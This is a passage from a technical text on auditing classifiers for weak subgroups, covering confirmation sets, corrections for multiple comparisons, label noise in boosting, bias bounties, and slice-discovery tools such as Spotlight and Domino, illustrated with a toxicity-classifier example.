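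The expected number is 25 even if the groups overlap, as they must when 1,000 groups of 50 come from 1,000 comments. Overlap makes the actual number less predictable, because a few misclassified comments can raise the error rate in many groups at once.

A boosting auditor also compares many rules and keeps the best when it fits a tree or a regression, even though it never lists 1,000 groups explicitly. It is hard to say how many rules it compares. Early stopping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the examples used to decide when to stop also affect which rules are kept.

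### Counting again on a confirmation set

The most reliable check is to count the errors again on labelled examples that neither the classifier nor the auditor has used.

1. Set the confirmation set aside before the audit starts.
2. After the audit, write each reported group down as a fixed rule that looks only at the input, and state which kind of error it should show.
3. Apply the rule to the confirmation set and count the errors once.
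4. If the group fails, drop it. Adjusting the rule and trying again on the same examples turns the confirmation set into a second audit set.

The 25 groups in the example that look weak by chance have an average error rate of about 21% in the audit set. On fresh comments, their average falls back to 10%. If each group has 50 fresh members, we expect fewer than one of the 25 to reach 20% again.

The new count is also an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. The familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/k), works badly for small groups. If a group of ten has no errors, for example, it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed error rate p among k members, its limits are

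(p + z²/2k ± z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table applies it to quoted insults, assuming that they again make up a tenth of the comments and that the classifier again gets 60% of them wrong.

| Confirmation set | Quoted insults | Errors | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 500 | 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
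| 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

Even the smallest set shows that the classifier has a higher error rate on this group than on other comments, where the rate is 4.4%, but measuring the difference precisely requires a much larger set.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor reports several groups, each could pass its test by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted overall risk by the number of tests. With five groups and an overall risk of 5%, each group has to pass its test at the 1% level.

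Applying the correction to the original search instead would require each of the 1,000 groups to pass at 0.005%, which takes at least 16 errors among 50 comments. A group with a true error rate of 20%, twice the average, would reach that number only 3% of the time. If the audit picks out this group and tests it alone on 50 fresh comments from it, ten errors are enough to pass at 5%, and the group has a 56% chance of reaching ten.

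An auditor who can tolerate a few false leads may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank/number of groups. With 20 groups, these limits rise from 0.0025 to 0.05. The method accepts every group up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way.

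A permutation test corrects for the search without requiring a count of the rules. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, use one in Conditional Bias Scan (CBS), which searches a protected class, such as Black defendants, for the subgroup where a classifier's predictions are most biased relative to comparable people outside the class. The test repeatedly shuffles who belongs to the class, reruns the whole search and records the highest score each time. A finding is significant at 5% if its score exceeds 95% of these highest scores. Boxer and colleagues note that a Bonferroni correction would be much faster but would detect far fewer real biases.

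For an audit of residuals, a similar test can simulate labels instead of shuffling a class. It labels each comment toxic with a probability equal to its score, then reruns the auditor. The scores are correct for these simulated labels, so any violation the auditor finds is due to chance. For the 100 quoted insults, the simulations would produce about 58 toxic comments, give or take 3, while the real data have none. If the classifier's scores are too extreme everywhere, the test will react to that general problem unless it is corrected first.

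A significant result doesn't show that the group has the right boundary. Boxer and colleagues ran CBS on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and found a bias against Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44% of Black men and 19% of other men as high risk. But when women were included, the figures were 42% for Black defendants and 20% for all others, so restricting the group to men changed little. An auditor should compare a narrow group with the broader group that contains it, as well as with everyone else.

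### Wrong labels

Fresh data do not expose mistakes that annotators repeat. If annotators tend to mark harmless comments in a certain dialect as toxic, they will do so in both the audit set and the confirmation set, and a classifier that judges those comments correctly will appear to fail on both. Conversely, if the annotators and the classifier both mistake quoted insults for abuse, the audit will miss those errors.

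Random labelling mistakes do less damage to a simple count. If the classifier's true error rate is e and annotators get each label wrong with probability n, the measured error rate is e(1 − n) + (1 − e)n. With both at 5%, the measured rate is 9.5%, and half of the apparent errors are labelling mistakes. But the mistakes are spread evenly across groups, so they don't create a weak group. They multiply the differences between groups by 1 − 2n, which here shrinks them by 10%.

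Boosting gives randomly mislabelled examples much more weight. Suppose an annotator has labelled "Thanks, that fixed it" as toxic. Nearly every rule will classify it as non-toxic, which counts as an error each time. If each rule has a weighted error of 0.4, one round raises this comment's weight by a factor of 1.5 relative to a comment that the rule gets right. After 20 such rounds, it weighs about 3,300 times as much as a comment that every rule got right. With the same votes, logistic weights would differ by a factor of only 58. An ambiguous comment gains weight in some rounds and loses it in others, so the highest weights tend to go to obvious cases with the wrong label.

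*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 2000) compares boosting with bagging, which trains each tree on a random sample of the data without concentrating on errors. Boosting was more accurate when there was little or no label noise, but bagging was much better when there was a lot.

Xiao, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust and Efficient Boosting Method using the Conditional Risk*, measured how much wrong labels harm AdaBoost on artificial data. They drew 500 training points from two overlapping clouds, reversed some of the labels and ran 200 rounds of AdaBoost with single-question rules. They also estimated how likely each label was to be correct, and tried discarding or reversing those more likely wrong than right. The table gives average error rates (%) on 10,000 correctly labelled test points.

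| Wrong training labels | AdaBoost | After discarding suspect labels | After reversing suspect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 13.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 17.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| 30% | 24.7 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

The clouds overlap so much that even the best possible rule has an error rate of 7.9%. Both repairs come close to that, but their estimates used the noise rate and the type of distribution, which an auditor wouldn't know. Another test used data with a wavy boundary and estimates based only on neighbouring points. With 30% of the labels wrong, reversing suspect labels lowered AdaBoost's error rate from 31.7% to 26.6%.

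Xiao and colleagues also plotted the average weights in each round. The average weight of the mislabelled points rose quickly and stayed high under AdaBoost, but it stayed much lower under their own method, which weights each possible label by its estimated probability. A list of the examples with the highest average AdaBoost weights therefore includes some labelling mistakes.

### What Long and Servedio proved

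Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that random label noise can make boosting no better than guessing. Their theorem covers algorithms that minimise the sum over the examples of a function of yf, where y is the label and f is the total vote. The function must be convex, smooth and non-increasing, have a negative slope at zero, and approach zero as yf grows. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the functions used in AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost as examples.

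For any such function and any noise rate above 0 and below 50%, there is a data set that the algorithm learns well with correct labels but can't learn with more than 50% accuracy when random noise flips labels at that rate. Stopping early or limiting the total size of the votes doesn't help.

*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes a version with 21 rules, in which giving every rule the same vote classifies all the examples correctly. If 10% of the labels are wrong, however, AdaBoost's error measure is lowest when the first 11 rules each have a vote of about 0.089 and the other ten each have about 0.027.

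| Type of example | Share | Right among the first 11 rules | Right among the other 10 | Total for the true label, equal votes of 1 | Total for the true label, AdaBoost's best votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 11 | 10 | +21 | +1.25 |
| Puller | 25% | 11 | 0 | +1 | +0.70 |
| Penalizer | 50% | 5 | 6 | +1 | −0.03 |

AdaBoost's best votes get all the penalizers wrong, which are half the data, because a tenth of the easy examples are mislabelled. With equal votes, any increase in the true label's narrow lead on pullers and penalizers increases its lead on easy examples 21 times as much. A large lead for the true label on the mislabelled examples adds heavily to the exponential loss. AdaBoost can reduce the total loss by favouring the first 11 rules, which raises the true label's lead on pullers but puts the wrong label ahead on penalizers.

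The theorem shows that such data sets exist, not that they are typical. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, AdaBoost still classified 75% of test points correctly when 30% of the training labels were wrong. The theorem also assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong and concerns weighted votes over a fixed set of rules. Long and Servedio note that some boosting algorithms, which build branching programs instead of votes, provably tolerate this noise.

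Later papers often leave these conditions out. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects examples, including a claim that every such algorithm is "inherently ill-suited" to this kind of noise. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure to linear separators, not to the loss or the algorithm. The theorem is also about the accuracy of the final vote, so an early rule can still pick out a real weak group. But because of the theorem, auditors have reason to distrust long runs on unchecked labels.

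### Relabelling, weight limits and robust losses

The best test for labelling mistakes is to have people relabel the reported group without seeing the old label, the classifier's answer or the reason for the check. The batch should include similar comments from outside the group, as well as the comments in it that the classifier seemed to get right. If annotators recheck only the 60 errors among the quoted insults and decide that ten are toxic after all, the error count falls to 50. But if they would also have judged five of the other 40 comments toxic, the classifier missed those five, and the correct count is 55.

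When time is short, auditors should check the labels in the confirmation set first. *BoostClean* (Krishnan, Franklin and colleagues, 2017), which uses boosting to choose repairs for faulty data, similarly accepts errors in the training labels but needs correct test labels to judge whether a repair works. During the audit itself, relabelling the examples with the highest weights is an efficient way to find mistakes, because mislabelled examples are concentrated there.

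Limiting the weights takes less computation. MadaBoost, for instance, never lets an example's weight exceed its starting value. But the theorem covers MadaBoost too, so the limit doesn't guarantee an accurate final vote. Xiao and colleagues compared their method with MadaBoost and LogitBoost on 17 real data sets at three noise levels. MadaBoost had lower error than their method in only 3 of 51 comparisons, and LogitBoost had lower error in 13 of 51.

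A robust loss goes further by giving almost no weight to examples that the vote gets badly wrong. BrownBoost does this with a non-convex function, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support the claim that it withstands random noise. This helps when the goal is an accurate predictor, but in an audit it can hide the weak group, because such a loss treats 60 quoted insults that the classifier confidently flags the same way as 60 mislabelled comments.

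Automatic label correction has the same weakness. When the noise rate is unknown, Xiao and colleagues estimate the probability that a label is correct as the share of the five nearest neighbours that have the same label. The nearest neighbours of a quoted insult may well be direct insults. If four of the five are labelled toxic, the quoted insult's correct "non-toxic" label gets a probability of 0.2, and the method treats the comment as probably toxic. These estimates are useful for deciding which comments a person should reread, but an auditor shouldn't use them to delete or change labels before someone has reread the comments.

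### Errors that no model could avoid

A group can have correct labels and a high error rate on fresh data even when the model has no defect. If 40% of the comments that contain only the word "Brilliant" are sarcastic insults, even the best model that sees only the text gets 40% of them wrong, which is four times the average error rate in the running example.

The website may still want to know about this group, for instance to send those comments to human moderators. But to show that the classifier has a defect, the auditor must show that a better answer was possible. A confirmed nonzero average residual is evidence of this, because scores that match the true frequencies have an average residual of zero. If the scores in a group are too high by b on average, subtracting b from each lowers the average squared error there by b². For quoted insults, that is 0.58², or about 0.34.

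### Bias bounties

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a scheme in which anyone who reports a weak group must also supply a model that does better on it. The scheme resembles the bug bounties that software companies pay to outsiders who find security flaws. The finder submits a pair (g, h), where g is a rule that picks out the group and h is the better model. The organisers measure the group's share of the data, μ, and the fall in its error rate, Δ, when h replaces the current model on that group. The product μ × Δ is the fall in the overall error rate, and the organisers accept the pair if this is large enough on held-out data.

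Suppose a finder in the running example submits the rule "contains an insult in quotation marks". The rule picks out the 100 non-toxic comments and 25 toxic ones that quote an insult to endorse it. The classifier correctly flags all 25 toxic comments but wrongly flags 60 of the non-toxic ones, so it gets 60 of the 125 wrong. A model h that never flags anything gets only the 25 toxic comments wrong, so Δ = 0.28, μ = 0.125 and the product is 0.035. Using h on this group reduces the total number of errors from 100 to 65.

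Because g depends only on the input, the finder cannot use the labels to leave out the 25 toxic comments. If it could, a model that never flags anything would be right on the whole group by definition. The result also depends on how the organisers measure error, because h lets through those 25 comments. The framework allows them to weight errors differently. If a missed toxic comment counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.4, the classifier's errors total 24 and those of h total 25, so the organisers would reject the pair.

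A confirmed improvement rules out pure noise in the group's labels. If the labels were coin tosses, every model would have an expected error rate of 50% on the group, and h could beat the classifier only by luck, which held-out data would expose. Globus-Harris and colleagues show more generally that a model is the best possible one exactly when no other model beats it on any group. The test doesn't rule out consistent labelling mistakes, though. If annotators always mark text in a certain dialect as toxic, a model that reproduces those labels will pass.

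An auditor can use this test without running a bounty. The test counts only the comments on which the two models disagree. For example, h might correct 12 of the classifier's errors in the group and make 4 new ones. If the two models were equally accurate on the group, a split at least this favourable to h would occur about 3.8% of the time.

#### Updating the model

After accepting a pair, the organisers use h for inputs that g picks out and the current model for all others. Each new pair goes at the top of the resulting decision list. Each update lowers the overall error by μ × Δ, so the process must end. If the initial error rate is 0.10 and every accepted pair lowers it by at least 0.02, there can be at most five updates. Total payments are therefore also capped if they are proportional to the improvement.

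A later update can undo an earlier one where groups overlap. For example, someone might next submit a model that is better on comments containing slurs but flags quoted slurs. The system then checks whether any earlier version of the decision list did better on a group it had already accepted. If so, it submits that version and the group as a new pair and, after the usual test, sends the group's members back to that version. The guarantee is loose for small groups. A group's error rate can still exceed its lowest earlier level by ε/μ, where ε is the improvement the bounty is meant to detect. For ε = 0.04 and μ = 0.125, that is 32 percentage points.

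#### Reusing the held-out data

Each verdict reveals something about the held-out examples, and a finder that submits many pairs could use this information to build pairs that fit only those examples. The framework therefore reports only whether it accepts a pair. It accepts a pair if the measured improvement is at least 0.75ε, and it stops after about 2/ε acceptances. Because of this limit, U submissions can produce only roughly U^(2/ε) different sequences of verdicts, and the held-out set must be large enough to give accurate answers along all of them.

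The number of examples required is 65 × ln(2U/δ)/ε³, where U is the number of submissions and δ sets the permitted risk of failure. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million adds only about 65%, but the requirement rises steeply as ε shrinks. With 1,000 submissions, ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives more than ten million examples. A small audit can't rely on this guarantee and should instead test a few groups once each.

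#### The student trial

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the scheme in a university class, where 83 students in 36 teams looked for weak groups in models trained on US census data. Nearly all the most successful teams combined their own ideas about groups with automatic searches, and they did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

One of the best teams had 15 pairs accepted and lowered the overall error rate from 28.0% to 16.7%. Its first two groups were men and women, which together include everyone in the data, and they brought the rate down to 17.0%. Most of the improvement came from replacing a weak starting model, and the other 13 groups contributed only 0.3 percentage points. The error rate on the final group, which held 0.09% of the data, fell from 56% to 32%. That drop could easily be luck, because the group was so small, students could see their held-out results, and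 the trial left out the protection against overfitting.

### How well auditors find planted groups

In a real audit the true biases are unknown, so researchers measure an auditor's accuracy by planting a bias and checking whether the auditor finds it. Boxer and colleagues created 100 data sets based on COMPAS, keeping the defendants' real attributes but generating artificial outcomes and predictions. In each data set, they chose a protected class at random and planted a bias in part of it, usually a part defined by two attributes, by either raising the predicted risk or lowering the true risk. They then compared CBS with Multiaccuracy Boost and with GerryFair, an implementation of the auditor by Kearns and colleagues.

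Accuracy was the number of people in both the planted and the reported group, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the planted group has 50 members and an auditor reports those 50 and 50 others, the accuracy is 0.5. All four versions of CBS were more accurate than both rivals. Multiaccuracy Boost came close to CBS when the bias covered the whole protected class but did poorly when it covered a small part. However, when Boxer and colleagues raised the true and predicted risk together, so that the predictions remained right, Multiaccuracy Boost was unaffected, while two versions of CBS wrongly reported the difference as a bias.

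Boxer and colleagues point out that they designed CBS for accurate detection, while the other two methods were not necessarily designed for that. An auditor in Multiaccuracy Boost only has to find enough of a pattern to improve the scores.

Their adaptation of Multiaccuracy Boost also put it at a disadvantage. According to their appendix, they reported one of the three parts on which the auditor trains (all the inputs, those scored above 0.5, or the rest), after removing everyone outside the protected class. They didn't use the function h, which distinguishes inputs within each part, to define the group. Reporting the whole class when the bias covers only a quarter of it gives an accuracy of 0.25, however well h singles out the right people. The same report is perfect if the bias covers the whole class, which may explain why Multiaccuracy Boost did well in that case.

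A second change probably made the results worse. Boxer and colleagues set negative residuals to zero when they scored each part, in order to look for bias in only one direction. Where a score of 0.5 is exactly right, half the residuals are +0.5 and half are −0.5, so setting the negative ones to zero raises the average from 0 to 0.25 and makes an unbiased group look biased. The experiment is good evidence that CBS can recover groups defined by a few attributes, but it tells us little about what a boosting auditor can find. A fairer test would report the inputs with the highest values of h and measure how much they overlap with the planted group.

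## Turning audit scores into a group people can recognise

A residual auditor returns a number for each comment, such as 0.55 or −0.02. Moderators and engineers need a description, such as "quotes an insult to report it", that they can apply to comments nobody has scored. The simplest way to get from the scores to a description is to read the comments.

### Reading high and low scores together

The reader first sorts the comments by the auditor's predicted residual. The toxicity scores at the top of the list are probably too high, those at the bottom are probably too low, and those with a predicted residual near zero are probably about right.

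If the reader looks only at the top of the list, too many descriptions fit. Suppose the top 20 comments all quote an insult to report it. They could also be described as comments that contain an insult, contain a quotation or complain about another user. If direct insults have predicted residuals near zero, the reader can rule out "contains an insult", and if harmless quotations do too, the reader can also rule out "contains a quotation". The most useful comparisons are between comments with similar toxicity scores, because otherwise the reader may only learn what makes a comment look toxic.

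Sorting inputs by the auditor's prediction is better than sorting them by the classifier's loss. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) looked at the Amazon reviews on which a sentiment classifier had its highest losses. Almost all were mislabelled, such as a complaint about a wasted purchase with a rating of four or five stars. An auditor predicts from the input alone, so one wrong label has much less effect on its ranking.

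Reading an unsorted list of errors is harder still. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, show all 155 mistakes that an image classifier made when picking out cars among 50,000 pictures. They found it slow and difficult to spot patterns, and several of the supposed mistakes were mislabelled cars. With a short list, the problem is instead that a few pictures fit many descriptions, as with the top-ranked faces in Kim and colleagues' study.

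### Rules from trees and searches

If the data include readable attributes, an auditor can train a shallow decision tree to predict the audit scores from them, then read off the conditions that lead to the highest-scoring region. This works even if the scores were computed from embeddings. The tree may reproduce the scores poorly, so the auditor needs to check its predictions against them first. Because a tree picks one split at a time, it can also miss a pair of conditions that matter only in combination. Its rules often contain conditions that nobody would use to describe a group, such as "has a quotation mark, doesn't contain 'thanks' and has more than 23 words".

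*iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) uses trees only to narrow the search for rules. It trains a random forest with at most three levels per tree to predict which texts a model gets wrong. It keeps the words that were useful for this prediction, usually fewer than 500, and tests rules built from them. A rule has at most two conditions and can't require a word to be absent. It must cover at least 5% of the texts and have a higher error rate than the whole data set. Rules can also use general measures such as length, but only grouped into low, medium or high at the 10th and 90th percentiles.

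In the running example, 5% is 50 comments, so the search could report the 100 quoted insults but not the 30 comments in coded slang. With 500 words, there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the reported rules need testing on a confirmation set.

The search can only use the attributes it is given. If none of them marks quotations, it may return the rule "contains 'called me'". That rule finds "He called me a pathetic idiot", but it misses insults introduced by "she wrote" and includes "you called me yesterday". To help users judge such a rule, iSEA shows SHAP values, which estimate how much each word raised or lowered the model's score. If "called" usually has little effect, it probably just appears near the words that cause the errors.

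### Captions from a model

Software can also write the description. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) chooses a phrase from a prepared list. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture of a dog lies close to the word "dog". It averages the embeddings of the images in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of unusual cars might be "car".

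Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the descriptions on image classifiers with known weak groups. The right name or a synonym ranked first among thousands of phrases for 35% of groups that were rare in the training data, 41% of groups that broke a misleading correlation and 39% of groups with many wrong labels. It ranked in the top ten for about half of the groups or slightly more. The method can only choose descriptions from its list of phrases, and "quotes an insult to report it" would be hard to express with a list of single words.

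An auditor can give a large language model 20 high-scoring comments and 20 similar comments with scores near zero, and ask what distinguishes the two lists. The model may write a plausible answer even if the lists differ only by chance. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, cite earlier evidence that automatic descriptions of the groups a classifier gets wrong are often nonsensical.

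One way to check the description is to have someone who hasn't seen the scores use it to sort 20 new comments, ten from each end of the auditor's score range. Someone who guessed would get about ten right, and would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. A good result shows that the description matches the auditor's scores, but those scores may still be wrong about the classifier.

### Boosting whole groups

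*BoostEMM* (van der Zon, Zeev Ben Mordehai and colleagues, 2017) makes describing the groups part of boosting itself. It combines AdaBoost with exceptional model mining, a search for groups defined by a few conditions in which some quantities are related in an unusual way. Here the quantities are the true label and the predicted label.

1. Train a simple rule on the weighted records and compute its weighted error, e.
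2. Search combinations of up to three conditions for groups on which the rule does badly. Rank each group by the logarithm of its size times a measure of failure, such as its weighted error rate.
3. Keep the six highest-ranked groups.
4. Multiply the weight of every record in those groups by (1 − e)/e, including the records that the rule got right.
5. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and start the next round.

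The logarithm keeps tiny groups from ranking first without giving large ones much of an advantage. With natural logarithms, the 100 quoted insults score ln(100) × 0.6, or 2.8. Ten comments that are all wrong score 2.3, and the full set of 1,000 comments scores 0.7.

Suppose the toxicity classifier is the first rule and the search returns only the quoted insults. Since e = 0.1, boosting multiplies their weights by nine.

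| Comments | Share of weight before | After AdaBoost | After BoostEMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted insult, classifier wrong | 6.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Quoted insult, classifier right | 4.0% | 2.2% | 20.0% |
| All others, classifier wrong | 4.0% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| All others, classifier right | 86.0% | 47.8% | 47.8% |

The main advantage for an audit is that the 40 scattered errors, which may include labelling mistakes, no longer gain weight. But the classifier's weighted error is now only 32%, compared with 50% under AdaBoost, so the next rule can repeat many of the same mistakes.

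Van der Zon and colleagues tested four measures of failure on data about income, credit-card fraud and online fraud at the Dutch bank Rabobank. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Income | Card fraud | Rabobank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost (better of two versions) | 0.787 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| BoostEMM, error rate | 0.606 | 0.592 | 0.660 |
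| BoostEMM, kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.500 | 0.735 | 0.500 |
| BoostEMM, missed positives | 0.241 | 0.907 | 0.500 |
| BoostEMM, false alarms | 0.500 | 0.566 | 0.500 |

BoostEMM did better than AdaBoost in only one of the 12 comparisons, on a test set with 98 frauds. The reported area under the curve of 0.241 is probably a mistake, because it equals the accuracy of calling everyone a high earner, which would give an area of 0.5. The paper says the error-rate version lost little accuracy on the two fraud data sets, but accuracy is a poor measure there because frauds are rare, and the area under the curve fell substantially.

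The false-alarm version shows how the method can get stuck. The first income rule classified everyone as a low earner, so there were no false alarms to distinguish one group from another. The search returned "not from the Netherlands", which covered all 39,073 training records. Raising every weight equally changes nothing, so the search returned the same group in each of the first five rounds.

The error-rate version found more useful groups. Its first group was people with large capital gains, excluding teenagers and people whose schooling ended in the seventh or eighth grade. The rule wrongly classified 1,615 of these 1,632 people as low earners. At Rabobank, fraud experts said the groups made sense to them and that the second round pointed towards a specific method of fraud. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the experts didn't test whether the descriptions predicted errors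 on new transactions, and the paper omits the details for confidentiality.

As with AdaBoost's weights, the first round is the most useful for an audit, provided the classifier under test supplies the predictions.

### Spotlight

Other methods look for weak groups without boosting. The Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, searches an embedding for a compact region where the average loss is high. It normally uses the last hidden layer of the model under test. If x is an example's position and μ is the centre of the region, the example's weight is

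k = max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0).

The weight is 1 at the centre, μ, and falls to zero with distance, and a larger τ makes the region smaller. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the sum of the weights above a chosen size, S. Without this minimum, the region would shrink to the single example with the highest loss. To find another group, the algorithm reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again, without changing the model's predictions.

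D'Eon and colleagues found that regions with about 0.1% of the data were too small to show a common property, while regions with 10% included too many low-loss examples, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. On a model that predicts sex from faces, the regions included side views, children and faces in shadow. On the Amazon reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. The researchers couldn't see the patterns in the review groups by reading alone, so they listed the words that were unusually common in each. The results on question answering and chest X-rays were less clear, and the researchers say they lacked the medical knowledge to judge some of the X-ray groups.

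They also tested the Spotlight on a failure they had planted. They took 3,000 images from 60 narrow categories, such as dog breeds, and gave random labels to the 50 images in one category. Over 600 runs, the Spotlight usually recovered this group with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of around 0.7. Ordinary clustering sometimes did as well but often did much worse. Because the planted failure consisted entirely of wrong labels, the test also shows that the Spotlight will flag a badly labelled group as readily as a real weakness.

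The Spotlight should work better than a linear residual auditor when the errors lie in a small region surrounded by correct answers. Suppose one number in the embedding measures how formal a comment is, and the classifier fails only on moderately formal comments. If the comments are spread evenly on both sides of that region, the best straight line through the residuals is flat, so the linear auditor finds nothing useful, but a spotlight can be centred on the region. The Spotlight also uses the loss, which is always positive, so false alarms and misses in the same region don't cancel.

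A residual auditor works better than the Spotlight when a moderate bias extends across the embedding in one direction, because no small region then stands out. It also handles ambiguous comments better. These comments have high losses even when the scores match the true frequencies, so the Spotlight may report them, but their residuals average to zero.

### Domino

Domino divides all the data into groups at once. It assumes that each example belongs to one of 25 hidden groups, and that each group has its own typical embedding, mix of labels and mix of predictions. For an example with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, the fit with group j is

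P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

The first factor is the group's share of the data, and the second is a bell-shaped distribution around the group's centre. The algorithm estimates how likely each example is to belong to each group, recalculates the groups' centres and mixes from those estimates, and repeats. It then reports the groups whose labels and predictions differ most.

The exponent γ sets how much weight the labels and predictions get relative to the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. If a comment's label has a probability of 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in another, the label alone favours the first group by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Domino would therefore tend to separate the 60 wrongly flagged quoted insults from the 40 correctly classified ones, even though they are the same kind of comment. This makes errors easy to see, but it also makes the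 error rate within a Domino group a poor guide to the error rate among all comments that fit the group's description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 trained models with known weak groups, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of the models may have had other weak groups that the test didn't count.

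The Domino paper also compared its grouping step with other methods, including Multiaccuracy Boost, all using the same embeddings. Each method was scored on the share of a reported group's ten most typical examples that belonged to the known group. For photographs with rare or badly labelled groups, Domino averaged 0.64, 105% more than the next-best method, a clustering tool called George. Multiaccuracy Boost therefore averaged no more than about 0.31.

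That is a large gap, but the residual auditor ran under unfavourable conditions. It used ridge regression to predict the slope of the loss, and that slope partly follows the label even where the classifier is right. Its step size was 0.1, so unless the slopes were large, each update changed the scores little and later rounds could return nearly the same group. D'Eon and colleagues dispute the results for their own method too, saying they don't match their experience. They suspect the test used too low a learning rate.

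Domino did less well when the model relied on a misleading correlation. In one example, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a necktie detector on photographs in which people with ties usually wore glasses. Among people without a tie, it was right 99.1% of the time overall but only 51.9% for those with glasses. Most of its false alarms were probably people with glasses, so a list of them would already reveal the group. Across the photographs with such correlations, sorting examples by type of error worked better than Domino's grouping.

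The choice of representation also affected the test results. With trained models on photographs, CLIP and another independent network both scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's own last layer. The gap was much smaller for groups that broke a correlation, presumably because a model that relies on glasses has to encode them.

Domino is better for images when several rare groups are likely and a good embedding is available. A residual auditor is easier to apply to new inputs because it doesn't need their labels.

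### Asking a person who belongs

A person who recognises a few members of a group can help find the rest. In active slice discovery, a program trains a small classifier to predict which examples belong to the group, has the person label an example whose membership is uncertain, and retrains the classifier with that label. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested this on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity data set, representing each comment by internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1. Choosing the most uncertain examples for labelling worked better than choosing varied or random ones.

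The best result was for a group called "disagree", defined by readers' reactions to the comments. A neural network reached 85.8% accuracy using 250 of the 12,504 membership labels. A simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%, or 1,000 to reach 83.0% with a different representation. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier and needed only a few hundred labels.

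The headline accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how common the group is. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, always answering "no" would be 80% accurate. Zhang and colleagues also report the highest test accuracy each method reached, which favours peaks that occur by chance. Because the groups already existed in the data, the experiment measures how little effort it takes to extend a known group, not whether a person would have noticed it.

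A membership classifier with 85.8% accuracy can also make a group's error rate look lower than it is. Suppose the classifier is right for 85.8% of quoted insults and 85.8% of other comments. Among the 1,000 comments in the running example, it would select about 86 quoted insults and 128 others. The toxicity classifier's error rate on this selection would be 27%, compared with 60% on quoted insults alone. Someone should therefore check membership by hand before measuring the group's error rate.

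### Do people reach the right description?

Johnson and colleagues tested whether such tools lead people to correct conclusions. They trained a network to detect objects in photographs and used Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot, to find groups of images in which it missed an object. As a baseline, they made groups by picking such images at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of up to 20 images and described in writing where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then collected images that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on comparable images of the same object.

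| Groups shown | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The students' descriptions fitted significantly more of the images with either tool than with random errors, but only Domino significantly raised the share of correct descriptions. The percentages cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found at least 15 matching images.

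Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. For the two tools, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out the errors within a kind of image and leave out similar images that the network gets right. The same could happen with comments. If 200 comments contain "pathetic" and the classifier gets 20 of them wrong, its error rate on them is 10%, the same as its average. A tool that shows only those 20 errors would make "contains 'pathetic'" look like a perfect description of a weak group.

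People also described the same group differently. Three students described each group from the two tools, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only a quarter of the groups and all different for 30%. An audit team should therefore collect several independent descriptions of each group and test each one.

The study was small, and its participants knew about machine learning but weren't experts on the images. The researchers used CLIP to find matching images, which may have favoured Domino because it also used CLIP. They drew these images from the same pool that the tools had searched, so chance errors in that pool may have made some descriptions look more accurate than they were. A person who reads a boosting auditor's highest-scoring examples also has to judge a whole group from a selection, although neither tool in the study was a boosting auditor.

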